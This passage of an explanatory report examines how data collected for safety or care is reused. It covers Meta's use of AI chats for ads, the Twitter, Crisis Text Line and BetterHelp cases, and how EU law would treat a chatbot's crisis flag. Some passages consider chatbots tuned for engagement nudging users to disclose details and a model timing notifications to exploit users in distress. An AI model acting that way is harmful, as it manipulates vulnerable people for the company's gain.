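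### Putting wellbeing into the objective

Some researchers would rather change what a ranking system optimizes for than withhold data about users' wellbeing from it. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), Jonathan Stray and co-authors propose that designers decide which values a system should serve, find ways to measure them and build the measurements into the product. Because clicks are a poor guide to many of these values, designers would also need other evidence, such as users' answers to surveys.

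In its simplest form, the proposal adds a term to the ranking score:

$$\text{score}(u,c) = E(u,c) + \lambda W(u,c).$$

$E$ is the predicted engagement from showing the post, $W$ is the post's predicted effect on the user's wellbeing, and $\lambda$ is how much engagement the company will give up for a unit of wellbeing. For the girl looking at flat stomachs, $E$ is high and $W$ is negative. If $\lambda$ is large enough, the pictures move down her feed even though she pauses over them.

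This is a serious argument against relying on walls alone. A ranking system that receives no information about wellbeing behaves as if $\lambda$ were zero, but its engagement term can still learn from every proxy for distress. Williams and colleagues' experiment also supports this argument, since the reward caused the harm there.

Facebook tried something similar in 2020. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes a series of experiments that staff called "P(Bad for the World)". Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world, and found that widely seen posts were more likely to be rated bad. It trained a model to predict which posts users would rate bad and demoted those posts in the news feed.

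Objectionable posts became less visible, but people also opened Facebook less often. Executives closely watched this metric, known internally as sessions. The results were "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", according to an internal summary. The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable material in people's feeds but didn't reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

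Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesperson, replied that the company never changes the news feed "solely" because of the effect on time spent. He also said that the people who had talked to the newspaper had no authority to make decisions. His reply is compatible with the internal summary, where the fall in sessions is given as the reason for trying another approach but isn't described as the only consideration.

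Users in the test were judging posts, not giving distress signals, and the newspaper's story was mainly about misinformation and hate speech after the US election. The test still shows what can happen to a wellbeing term once a company has one. If the company ships only versions that leave sessions unchanged, it can raise $\lambda$ only until sessions start to fall. Such versions can still help users, as the second one presumably did, but the version that removed more of what users objected to was not shipped.

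One test can't show that this always happens, and Meta has sometimes made engagement count for less. Tech Policy Press reports that Facebook eventually reduced the effect of comments and shares on ranking, and stopped optimizing for them on political content. It did so after finding that removing some engagement incentives led to fewer negative experiences, including bullying reports and views of violent content.

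Short experiments may also make the conflict look worse than it is. A drop in sessions shows up within days, while people who feel better about an app might still be using it three years later as a result. Stray and co-authors list optimizing for long-term outcomes among the field's unsolved problems. Running experiments for longer won't help users who have become dependent on a product, though, because they keep coming back anyway.

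Putting wellbeing into the objective this way also creates a privacy problem, because it produces the sort of data that a firewall is supposed to contain. A system that predicts how much a picture of a thin woman will hurt a particular girl has in effect predicted that she is vulnerable, and another team could use that prediction to choose ads for her.

Scoring posts instead of people avoids much of this. Facebook's 2020 model predicted whether users would consider a post bad for the world, which doesn't require a list of users who are easily upset. Instagram could likewise show all teenagers fewer body-focused posts, which its own advisory council on eating disorders has urged it to limit. Teenagers who enjoy fitness videos without being harmed would see fewer of them. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for protecting the others without recording who they are, but it would probably reduce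 engagement, so a company that insisted on no drop in sessions might reject it too.

### Conversations with Meta AI

Meta has since added a richer source of information about how people feel. Meta (2025) announced in October that from 16 December it would use people's text and voice interactions with its generative AI features to personalize posts, reels and ads. Its example was a user who chats about hiking and then sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or ads for boots. Meta doesn't use conversations from before 16 December, according to MacRumors (2025).

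Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, found that the AI interaction data covered by Facebook's revised privacy policy includes prompts, the AI's responses, the actions people request, their feedback, and what other people tell the AI about a user. If a woman asks Meta AI how to support her brother after a suicide attempt, she may therefore be adding to what Meta knows about him. The policy lists both safety and personalization among the purposes for using these interactions, so any separation between the two has to come from Meta's internal rules.

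Meta says it doesn't use conversations about the following topics to show people ads:

- health
- religious views and philosophical beliefs
- political views
- sexual orientation
- racial or ethnic origin
- trade union membership

Depression presumably counts as health, but the list leaves out loneliness, grief, divorce and debt, most of which OpenAI's ad policy covers. US health privacy law doesn't make up for these omissions, because it doesn't cover general-purpose chatbots, as King (2025) told a House subcommittee.

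The exclusion is also worded to cover only ads. In its announcement, Meta doesn't promise to keep a conversation about depression from influencing which reels someone sees, and those reels could in turn influence the ads. Suppose a man tells Meta AI that he has been depressed since his wife left. The ad system doesn't use the conversation, but his feed starts to include reels about heartbreak, and he watches them to the end. Meta uses what people watch to choose ads, so he begins to see ads for online counselling.

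This example is invented, and nothing shows that Meta's systems do this. The restriction on the original conversation would prevent it only if the restriction also applied to data the feed derives from that conversation. Meta has a system for tracking data by purpose that might enforce this, but in a 2021 internal memo its engineers doubted that the company had enough control over how its systems used data.

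At launch, Meta left out the EU, the UK and South Korea "for now" while it talked to regulators, according to RTÉ's *Meta to use AI chats to personalise content and ads from December*. European law restricts profiling for ads. Elsewhere, people who use Meta AI can't opt out, although they can adjust their ad preferences and feed controls. WhatsApp is a partial exception. If a user hasn't added WhatsApp to Meta's Accounts Center, which links accounts across its apps, Meta won't use their AI chats there to personalize their other accounts.

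Meta presented the change as a modest step. Christy Harris, its privacy policy manager, said people already assumed that Meta was using their chats this way, and the company stressed that ads would not appear inside the conversations. In *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business* (Roytburg, 2025), the linguist Emily Bender said that people confide in chatbots under an "illusion of privacy". She expected the change to strengthen Meta's incentive to keep people talking, and feared that chatbots might start nudging them to disclose things that make them easier to target.

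Even without ads in the chat, Meta has an incentive to prolong conversations, because longer ones now give it more to base ads on elsewhere. The company already tunes its AI characters for engagement, as Nie and colleagues described. It is much less clear that Meta would train a chatbot to extract personal details. Nobody has produced evidence that it does, and a reward for engagement might encourage personal questions anyway if people enjoy answering them.

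In *Better Personalization and Changes to Controls for Your Activity From Other Businesses* (2026), Meta announced that it would use information from other businesses, such as what people buy on other websites, to personalize feeds and AI responses as well as ads. The change was due to start in July in the US and a number of other countries. Someone who buys sleeping tablets online might then get different answers from Meta AI, though Meta's own example was buying a tent. Users can still stop Meta from using this data for personalization, but Meta withdrew the setting that let them disconnect it from their accounts.

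Meta's most recent account of the chat data comes from Japan, where a working group at the communications ministry questioned four large companies, mostly in writing. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *Meta AIとの会話を広告に使用 総務省WG、大手4社の利用者情報の点検結果まとめる* (2026) reported the results in November:

| Company | Does it use AI conversations for ads? |
|---|---|
| Meta | Yes, for users aged 18 and over |
| LINE Yahoo | Shows ads that match the user's prompt, and was considering using past chats |
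| Google | Says it doesn't use Gemini conversations for targeted ads |
| TikTok | Says it doesn't use conversations to personalize ads |

The age limit protects teenagers, and Meta's 2025 announcement hadn't mentioned one. All four companies said they use AI to detect sensitive information, a category that includes health. Meta, like OpenAI, therefore seems to need a distress signal before it can withhold an ad. At all four, opting out of ad targeting doesn't delete a user's data, which the company may keep using for other purposes.

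If Google's answer is accurate, a company can run both a chatbot and a large ad business without using people's conversations to target ads.

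## Twitter, Crisis Text Line and BetterHelp: data given for safety or care, then reused

Nobody has shown that Meta's ad system learned to find insecure teenagers, but in three other cases a regulator detailed the reuse of people's data or the organisation acknowledged it. Twitter targeted ads with phone numbers that people had given to secure their accounts. Crisis Text Line, a US charity, shared conversations with people in crisis with a company that made customer-service software. BetterHelp, an online counselling company, told advertising platforms who had sought therapy.

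### Twitter's security prompts

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Other Equitable Relief* (2022), filed on behalf of the FTC, describes three points at which Twitter asked for contact details:

| Reason Twitter gave | When the prompts began | Users who gave details |
|---|---|---|
| Two-factor authentication (a code sent by text at login) | May 2013 | about 2 million |
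| Recovering an account after losing the password | June 2015 | about 37 million |
| Proving who you are after suspicious activity | December 2013 | about 104 million, counted from September 2014 |

Nearly three quarters of the total came from the last prompt. Twitter could require these users to enter a phone number or email address before restoring full access, so most of the people affected had not volunteered for an extra safety feature.

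None of the screens mentioned advertising. But from 2014, advertisers could upload lists of email addresses and phone numbers, or bring in lists from data brokers, and Twitter matched them against the details it held. For example, a shoe shop might have a former customer's phone number that she had never given to Twitter. If Twitter locked her account and she entered the number to unlock it, the shop could then pay to show her ads there.

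The complaint doesn't explain how the numbers got from the security features to the matching service. The simplest explanation is that both used the same contact field. This would fit what Twitter's chief privacy officer said, as quoted in the Free Speech Project's *Twitter pays $150 million settlement for breaking privacy rules*, that the details "may have been inadvertently used for advertising". But the practice lasted until September 2019, and Twitter earned 88% of that year's revenue from ads. Twitter itself made the practice public in October 2019.

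The FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A company deceives people if it misrepresents or leaves out something that would matter to their decision. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The case against Twitter rested on deception, because Twitter had told users the details were for security without mentioning ads.

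Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Agrees to Pay $150 Million to Settle FTC Data Probe* (2022) explains that the FTC can't fine a company for a first violation. The agency could seek a penalty from Twitter because a 2011 order already barred the company from misrepresenting how it protected users' private information. Twitter settled without admitting or denying the allegations. It agreed to pay $150 million, about 5% of its 2019 advertising revenue, or roughly a dollar for each person who had given contact details.

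The *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022) bars Twitter from using contact details for ads if it obtained them for security before the order took effect. The order doesn't ban this use of details collected later, but mainly requires Twitter to be honest about what it does with them.

The order also requires Twitter to write a review before launching any product that poses a material privacy risk. The review must record the context in which Twitter collects the data, such as a security settings page, and any limits on use that follow from that context. Twitter must then enforce those limits with safeguards, including yearly training and written attestations from staff. This comes close to purpose limitation for a single company, except that Twitter identifies the limits itself. Outside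 assessors must check this process regularly for twenty years. Twitter must also let people use multi-factor authentication without giving a phone number, which leaves it with less data to misuse.

The remedy could stop the matching because matching is only a lookup, which a company can switch off. It couldn't recall ads people had already seen or remove whatever Twitter's ad models had learned from their clicks.

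Like the phone numbers Twitter collected, a chatbot's crisis flag would be a by-product of a safety feature, held by a company that might have a commercial use for it. But unlike a phone number, the flag can reveal something about the user's state of mind. Twitter's users also knew they had provided their numbers, while someone whose messages trigger a crisis classifier may not know that a flag exists.

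### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Crisis Text Line offers free support by text message from trained volunteers. In 2018 it began licensing conversations, with identifying details removed, to Loris.ai, a for-profit company it had helped create. Nancy Lublin ran both organisations.

*Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (boyd, 2022), written by a founding member of the charity's board, describes the series of smaller steps through which the data reached Loris. The charity first stored conversations so that one volunteer could take over from another and people could pick up where they had left off. It then used them to improve volunteers' training and to identify the most urgent incoming messages. Later it gave approved researchers access to scrubbed conversations. Using the conversations for training, triage and research went beyond helping the person who had written the messages, but it could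 plausibly help someone else in crisis.

Volunteers then told the board that their training was useful at work. Lublin proposed selling similar training to companies, and the board agreed to create a separate business, Loris, in which the charity would keep a significant share. The board refused Loris full access to the charity's systems and used an agreement modelled on the one for researchers. According to boyd, Loris could use the data only to build models for training that would improve mental health more broadly. By March 2018, Loris was offering a trial version of customer-service software.

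People who texted Crisis Text Line had agreed to terms of service, linked at the start of each conversation. The charity could cite these terms as permission, but boyd knew that nobody in crisis would read them and wrote that "A ToS is not consent".

The charity had also made a much clearer promise on a page for researchers that was online from February 2016: "no commercial use. Never ever ever" (quoted in Reierson, 2024, *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”*). The wording had gone by late July 2017. Loris was formed that November and received its licence in January. Reierson is a former volunteer who campaigns against the charity's data practices, but he cites archived copies of the page. Few texters would have seen it, since it was aimed at researchers, but the charity had still considered commercial use and publicly ruled it out.

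The charity defended the arrangement by stressing that the data was anonymous and that Loris might help fund the service. Money was a concern. The charity's income in 2017 was $2.6 million, according to Mashable's *Crisis Text Line tried to monetize its users*, and boyd recalls that large technology companies sent it people in crisis while paying little or nothing. By 2020, though, its income had reached $49 million. Its chief executive, Trujillo (2025), says in *Response From Crisis Text Line* that in the end the charity made no financial gain from the arrangement.

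Anonymity is a weaker defence than it sounds. The agreements with researchers prohibited them from trying to identify who had written a scrubbed conversation, because boyd knew this might be possible. The charity also cited praise from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group. The Verge's *Crisis Text Line stops sharing conversation data with AI company* (2022) reported EPIC's reply that it had been discussing academic research and had never done a technical review.

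EPIC (2022) argued that commercial use of Crisis Text Line's messages was unethical, however thoroughly the charity had anonymized them. Someone who writes to a helpline about wanting to die may object to helping a company build customer-service software, even if no one can trace the message to them.

The charity had a data ethics committee that reviewed requests from academics. Its members were apparently not consulted about the commercial transfer of data to Loris, according to *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent* (Eysenbach, 2025), an editorial in the journal that had published the committee's guidelines. A chatbot company could make the same mistake by requiring approval for outside research on crisis conversations but not for use by its own product teams.

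The charity says its relationship with Loris had always been open, but it attracted little attention until Politico wrote about it on 28 January 2022. Three days later the charity ended the data sharing. In its statement, *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service*, Crisis Text Line says that it asked Loris to delete the data and that Loris had not accessed any since the beginning of 2020. According to boyd, the board had frozen the agreement and planned to reconsider it once a new chief executive was in place.

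Besides public anger, the charity faced pressure from Brendan Carr, a member of the Federal Communications Commission, who had written to demand that the sharing stop immediately, according to Eysenbach. Carr later called for an FTC investigation, the Benton Institute reported. The FTC Act generally doesn't cover charities, but it does cover for-profit companies such as Loris.

Loris had already built products by the time the sharing ended. Vice's *Crisis Text Line and the Silicon Valleyfication of Everything* pointed out that the charity hadn't said whether products built with texters' data would stay on sale. Deleting the transcripts would have prevented new uses of them but wouldn't have changed software Loris had already trained.

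Of the three cases, this one involves the data most like what a chatbot collects, since people were describing a crisis in their own words. As at Chai, the text was valuable for training without a distress flag, but the reuse affected people differently. Nothing suggests that Loris or the charity used the conversations to keep texters chatting or to sell them anything. The reuse instead damaged trust, which a crisis service needs if people are to contact it.

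### BetterHelp's lists

BetterHelp collected its data before counselling began, through a sign-up questionnaire that covered people's health and their reasons for seeking therapy. Choate's *FTC Orders BetterHelp to Pay $7.8M in AdTech Ruling* quotes the company's assurance that "your health information will stay private between you and your counselor". The company also said that it never shared people's email addresses with anyone.

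According to the FTC, BetterHelp shared the health information of more than 7 million people with Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising. Lesley Fair, an FTC lawyer, gives two examples. In 2017 the company uploaded the email addresses of all its current and former clients, nearly 2 million, to Facebook to show them ads asking them to refer their friends. It also used answers to its questionnaire to tell Facebook which of 1.5 million visitors and users had been in therapy before.

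An email address doesn't normally count as health information. But everyone on these lists had approached a counselling service, so being on a list revealed that they had looked for therapy. The list worked like a vulnerability flag, even though it contained no field for mental health. (The hashed addresses that OpenAI sends to its advertising partners reveal much less, because people use ChatGPT for almost everything.)

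BetterHelp hashed the addresses before uploading them, turning each one into a string of letters and numbers. The same address always produces the same string, so Facebook could hash its own users' addresses and look for matches. Hashing protects an address from a stranger who intercepts the list, but not from a company that already knows the address. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp knew Facebook would be able to identify people this way (Privacy + Security Academy, 2023). Akerman's *FTC Cracks Down on BetterHelp’s Sharing of Health Information for Advertising* reports that Facebook matched more than 4 million addresses to accounts in 2017 and 2018.

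BetterHelp also had Facebook build "lookalike" audiences, groups of users who resembled its clients. This is more worrying than showing ads to the clients themselves, because it uses people known to have sought therapy to find others who may have told nobody that they are struggling. The FTC alleged that the practice brought BetterHelp tens of thousands of new customers. Some of them may have been glad to find a counsellor, but BetterHelp found them by using details its clients had shared to get help.

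The news website Jezebel reported the data sharing in February 2020. According to The Verge, the FTC said that BetterHelp's customer-service staff then received scripts with false denials for worried customers. BetterHelp later said that the settlement was not an admission of wrongdoing and that its behaviour was standard for the industry (FIPA's *BetterHelp shared users’ sensitive health data, FTC says*). If its behaviour was standard, many other companies were probably sending similar lists.

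The FTC announced the case in March 2023 and finalised its order in July. BetterHelp had to pay $7.8 million, which went towards partial refunds for people who had paid for its services between August 2017 and December 2020. Those who had only filled in the questionnaire got nothing. The order has three main restrictions on data:

- BetterHelp may not share health data for advertising at all, and a user's consent doesn't lift this ban.
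- It may not share personal information with certain outside companies to show more ads to people who have already visited its site or used its service.
- Before sharing personal information for any other purpose, it must tell people what it will share, with whom and why, and get their express consent.

BetterHelp also had to tell the recipients to delete the data. Deletion could empty the lists, but the order bound only BetterHelp, and deleting the data couldn't remove anything Facebook's ad models had learned from how the people on those lists behaved.

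The BetterHelp case is the closest to the fear about chatbots and advertising, because the company learned that people needed help and used that knowledge to sell to them and to others. The order's restrictions deal with sharing, so a similar order could miss a chatbot company that uses a distress flag internally to increase retention. If BetterHelp had used its questionnaire to pick which lapsed clients should get an emotional email, the advertising ban would not have applied.

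### Deleting the model as well as the data

The FTC has a stronger remedy for systems that learn from data, which is to make the company delete the models as well as the data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC had alleged that Everalbum misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and any face recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos. A year later WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case about Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children. The government alleged that the app had collected data from children under 13 without proper parental permission. WW agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any models or algorithms built with it.

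This remedy exists because a trained model keeps what it learned from data after the data is deleted. A companion app might store crisis flags for a year and feed them into the system that times its notifications. If that system has to look up a user's flag each time, deleting the flags will disable what it learned to do with them. But if the company has also used the flags to train another model to recognise vulnerable users from their wording and the times they use the app, that model will still recognise them after the flags are deleted, along with new users who were never flagged. The company has to delete or retrain that model to undo the misuse.

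Requiring a company to delete the model also changes its incentives. A fine of a dollar per user may be worth paying if the company can keep the product that the data improved, but losing the product's models would harm its business much more.

The remedy is easiest to apply to small, specialised systems. A company could cheaply retrain a reward model as small as Chai's on clean data. A regulator would probably hesitate to order the destruction of a leading chatbot's main model over a small share of misused conversations, because that model learns from an enormous amount of material and is very expensive to train. But a chat model trained against a tainted reward model learns its preferences, so deleting only the reward model would leave the harmful behaviour in place.

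The company also has to know which models the data reached. This requires data lineage, a record of where each piece of data came from and which systems and models it went into. Without that record, a company might certify in good faith that it had deleted everything while a forgotten ranking model trained on the data was still in use.

### How far US law would protect a distress flag

In the Twitter case and most of the BetterHelp case, the FTC objected to the difference between what the company told people and what it did, so these cases don't establish that a company must use safety data only for safety. According to the law firm WSGR, six of the eight counts against BetterHelp alleged deception and two alleged unfairness.

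The FTC would therefore find it easiest to act against a chatbot company that breaks a specific promise. OpenAI, for example, has said that it did not design its safety summaries for general personalization. If it used them to choose which users to send notifications to, the FTC could argue that it had deceived people, much as Twitter had.

The FTC would find it harder to act against a company that promises less. Suppose a companion app's policy allows it to use conversations "to improve and personalise the service" and doesn't mention crisis flags. The FTC could still argue that showing someone a helpline banner implies a protective purpose, and that the company should have disclosed any other purpose. It made roughly that argument about Twitter's security prompts, but Twitter had stated the purpose on the screen. A user who sees a banner with a phone number learns much less about how the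 company will use the crisis flag that triggered it.

An unfairness claim doesn't depend on a promise, so it could apply to companies that made none. WilmerHale's *FTC Continues Enforcement Focus on the Use and Disclosure of Health Information* (2023) describes one such claim against BetterHelp, that it failed to get express consent before "collecting, using, and disclosing" health information. The word "using" could cover a company that never shares a distress flag. But WilmerHale saw the claim as an aggressive reading of the FTC's powers, and BetterHelp settled, so no court ruled on it. The FTC would also have to show substantial injury. Telling Facebook that someone has sought therapy is a fairly clear harm. It would be harder to prove that a lonely user was substantially injured because an app used a distress flag to keep them chatting for another half hour, particularly if they said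 they enjoyed it.

One count against Twitter did concern purpose directly. Twitter had certified that it followed the Privacy Shield, a framework for transferring personal data from Europe to the US. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that Twitter's use of security details for ads broke the framework's rule against processing data in a way "incompatible with the purposes for which it has been collected". The FTC could enforce that rule only because Twitter had publicly promised to follow it, whereas European law applies the limit with or without a promise.

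## European law: the limits on reusing a distress flag

European law restricts the reuse of distress flags, whereas the US cases were mostly about misleading statements. The main statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU.

Suppose a woman in Lyon tells a chatbot that she wants to die. A crisis classifier flags her as suicidal, the app shows her a helpline, and the company stores the flag. The company's retention team has noticed that flagged users often open messages late at night, and it asks to add the flag to the model that schedules notifications.

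### What the data was collected for

The purpose limitation rule in Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR bars incompatible reuse and also requires a company to collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes. According to Thomas Helbing's legal commentary *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)* and its companion pages, the company must specify the purpose by the time processing begins. If the growth team later finds a use for the flag, it therefore can't add that use to the original purpose.

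The company could argue instead that the purpose never changed. The flag comes from chat messages, and the privacy policy lists "improving the service" as a use of chats. Better-timed notifications count as an improvement by the growth team's metrics.

A company can't necessarily avoid purpose limitation by describing its purposes so broadly that nothing is incompatible with them, as critics often object that it can. Thomas Helbing writes that general labels such as "advertising" or "IT security" aren't specific enough, and "improving the service" is at least as vague. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority (C-252/21), Meta argued that its interest in improving its product justified combining users' data from other websites and apps with their Facebook accounts. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, accepted that such an interest could be legitimate, but doubted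 that it could override users' rights given how much data Meta was processing.

A company could avoid the vagueness problem by stating in its policy from the start that it uses signs of suicidal thinking to decide when to send notifications. The purpose would then at least be specific, but few companies would want to disclose this, and the company would still need a legal basis for doing it.

### The compatibility test

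If the purpose has changed, the company has to assess whether the new one is compatible with the old. Article 6(4) lists five factors, which Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 6* summarises. Applied to the growth team's request, they come out roughly like this:

| Factor | The growth team's request |
|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Weak. The helpline is there to get the woman help, which may mean leaving the app, and the notifications are there to bring her back. |
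| Context of collection | She was confiding in the chatbot during a crisis and would not expect the marketing side of the company to hear of it. |
| Nature of the data | Among the most sensitive there is, and probably health data in the legal sense. |
| Consequences for her | More use of the app late at night, possibly at the expense of sleep or of seeing other people. A well-timed message might also comfort her. |
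| Safeguards | The company could replace her name with a code, but the notification still has to reach her phone. |

The request almost certainly fails. But the factors have no set weights and the list isn't exhaustive, so a company has some room to argue. Conaty (2022), in *Subjects’ data and GDPR*, noted that companies had little guidance on the test dating from after the GDPR took effect.

Other uses of the flag are easier to defend. If a safety team used it to check on the woman the next morning, the new purpose would be close to the original one and she would be less surprised. The company could strengthen its case by not sharing the open rate with the growth team.

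Product experiments are harder to judge. The GDPR treats further processing for statistical purposes as compatible with the original purpose if the company applies suitable safeguards, but under its preamble the results must not be used to support decisions about particular people. A report comparing how many flagged and unflagged users return after a redesign might qualify, but a model that decides when to message a particular user would not. The growth team could still use the report to learn which features retain vulnerable users.

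### Whether an inferred crisis is health data

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to special categories of data, including data concerning health, which the regulation defines as personal data related to someone's physical or mental health that reveals information about their health status. If the woman writes that she has depression and wants to die, her message clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether the flag does, because it is based on a classifier's score rather than a doctor's diagnosis.

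The Court of Justice has interpreted "special-category data" broadly. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required some officials to declare their interests, and the national ethics commission published the declarations online, including the name of the official's spouse or partner. In 2022 the court ruled (C-184/20) that publishing the name counted as processing special-category data, because readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation from it. The policy think tank CIPL (2026) describes the resulting rule as covering data from which someone can infer a sensitive characteristic "with a sufficient degree of likelihood".

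In its 2023 Meta ruling, the court held that when processing reveals information in a special category, Article 9 applies whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. Crisis classifiers are often wrong (in the earlier worked example, only about 12% of flagged users were at risk), but the ruling makes it difficult for the company to argue that its flags therefore reveal nothing. In a 2024 case about an online pharmacy (C-21/23), the court also held that orders for non-prescription medicines are health data even though the customer may be buying them for somebody else.

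A company could still design a flag that reveals less about a person's health, as Anthropic's does. A record of "banner shown" reveals less than a record of "suicidal". But the growth team wants the flag because it predicts how people in distress behave, and a company that uses it that way will struggle to argue that it reveals nothing about their mental state.

Once the flag counts as health data, Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing it unless an exception applies. The only exception that covers using the flag to increase user retention is the user's explicit consent.

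If the law is read broadly enough to stop the growth team from using a distress flag, the safety team also needs an exception to show a helpline banner. The exception for protecting someone's vital interests applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, and someone typing on her phone can usually consent. The exception for health care generally requires a professional bound by secrecy. A careful company would therefore ask for explicit consent to crisis detection when people sign up, or rely on a specific law that permits it. A regulator seems unlikely to fine a company for showing a helpline number, but the uncertainty may discourage companies from building better detectors.

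The broad reading helps with proxies. If the company keeps the flag from the notification model but gives it the full text of the woman's messages, the model still receives health data, whether or not anyone has labelled it. The court also held in the Meta case that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, the prohibition covers the whole set even if only one item is sensitive. The time she opens the app probably isn't health data by itself, since many people are awake at 2 a.m. for reasons unrelated to their health. But a model that combines the time with other clues to find people in distress might create health data.

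Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, obtained another ruling against Meta in October 2024 (C-446/21). The court held that a social network may not target ads using all the personal data it has gathered, without limits on time or type of data, because data minimisation allows a company to process only the data it needs for its purpose. The court also held that Schrems's mention of his sexual orientation at a public event did not entitle Meta to personalise ads using other data about his sexuality obtained outside its platform. By the same logic, a user who posts publicly about her depression hasn't given a chatbot company permission to search her private chats for signs of it.

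The Schrems case concerned ads, but data minimisation applies to every purpose. The growth team would have to explain why it needs to know that a user was suicidal to decide when to send her a notification, since the times she usually opens them would work nearly as well.

### What consent can rescue

A company doesn't need the compatibility test if the user consents to the new purpose. Under the GDPR, consent must be specific, informed and freely given, and the user must be able to withdraw it as easily as she gave it. For health data, it must also be explicit.

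Ticking a box to accept the terms of service doesn't meet this standard. The company would have to ask something like "May we use signs that you are suicidal to decide when to send you notifications?" Most people would probably refuse. There would be serious doubt about whether the woman had chosen freely if the app asked her during the crisis, or if she had to agree in order to keep talking to a companion she depended on. In the 2023 Meta case, the court said that users must be able to refuse processing the service doesn't need and still use an equivalent version, if necessary for an appropriate fee.

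Consent works much better for a feature that users want. An app could ask a new user, while she is calm, whether she would like a message the morning after a bad night. If she agrees, the company can use the flag to send it. Her consent doesn't allow the company to use the flag to decide when to advertise its premium subscription, because that is a different purpose.

Even with valid consent, the company must process the data fairly and use no more than it needs, and the bans in the EU's laws on platforms and AI still apply.

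### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, contains two bans that look useful. Article 26(3) forbids online platforms from showing ads based on profiling with special categories of data. Article 28(2) forbids them from showing profiling-based ads to users they know with reasonable certainty are minors. Neither ban makes an exception for consent.

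Neither article gives the woman in Lyon much protection. Both concern ads, which the DSA defines as messages that somebody pays the platform to promote, so a notification sent to bring her back to the app doesn't count. Both also apply only to online platforms, which store information from users and spread it to the public. A private conversation with a chatbot doesn't fit that definition. A companion app where users publish characters for others to talk to may be a platform with respect to that feature, but its private chats may still not be covered.

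On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The category is for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The two advertising bans apply to platforms, not search engines, so the designation doesn't appear to extend them to ChatGPT.

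ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act does bring other duties. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to start assessing and reducing systemic risks, including harm to users' physical and mental well-being. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) add in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI must include its advertising system in that assessment, publish a repository of ads and accept independent audits. OpenAI announced in the summer that it was opening ChatGPT to advertisers across Europe.

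It is unclear how much of ChatGPT this covers. OpenAI reported 159.1 million users of its search function in the EU, but many conversations never search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the DSA also requires companies to assess a service's "related systems", and that the chat function arguably counts as one. If the Commission agrees, OpenAI may have to examine whether reusing distress signals could harm users' mental health. This duty would require OpenAI to assess and reduce the risk but would not ban the reuse outright, and it would not apply to companion apps below the threshold of 45 million users.

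The GDPR narrows this gap because it applies to chatbots however the DSA classifies them. The company would need the woman's explicit consent to use the flag to choose ads, so the DSA's ban would matter mostly if she had consented.

### The AI Act

Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, bans AI systems from exploiting people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

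The ban suits this problem well in one respect, because it covers systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those designed to do so. A notification model that learned to message people at their lowest moments could therefore fall under it even if nobody at the company had planned this.

The Act covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and a suicidal crisis may not fit any of these. It isn't a matter of age. The Act's preamble takes its definition of disability from an earlier EU directive, which refers to long-term impairments. A woman who has had severe depression for years may be covered, while one who became suicidal last week after a break-up may not, although the classifier gives both the same flag. The social or economic ground is aimed at circumstances such as extreme poverty. In its 2025 guidelines on the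 banned practices, the Commission accepted that temporary situations such as unemployment or heavy debt may count, but it excluded loneliness because anyone can experience it. A passing crisis unrelated to money or social position is probably excluded for the same reason.

A lawyer for the woman could invoke Article 5(1)(a), which protects everyone. It bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision, again only where the harm is significant. A message from a companion saying that it is frightened and needs her might qualify. A plain "You have a new message", sent at an hour when she finds it hard to resist, is a weaker case. Under either ban, it would be difficult to prove that extra time in an app caused significant harm, though easier if she had put off getting help because of it.

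The Act also regulates emotion recognition systems. It bans them in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and requires anyone using them elsewhere to inform the people exposed to them. But it defines them as systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so a classifier that detects despair from the text of a message isn't one. Under the Commission's guidelines, the definition covers analysis of people's typing rhythm but not of what they write. The same app could therefore face different duties if the woman switches from typing to voice and it starts to infer her emotions from her tone.

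Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, observes that the AI Act's bans weren't written with relationships between people and chatbots in mind. The GDPR still protects the woman in Lyon better, because under it she doesn't have to prove that she belongs to a vulnerable group or has suffered harm.

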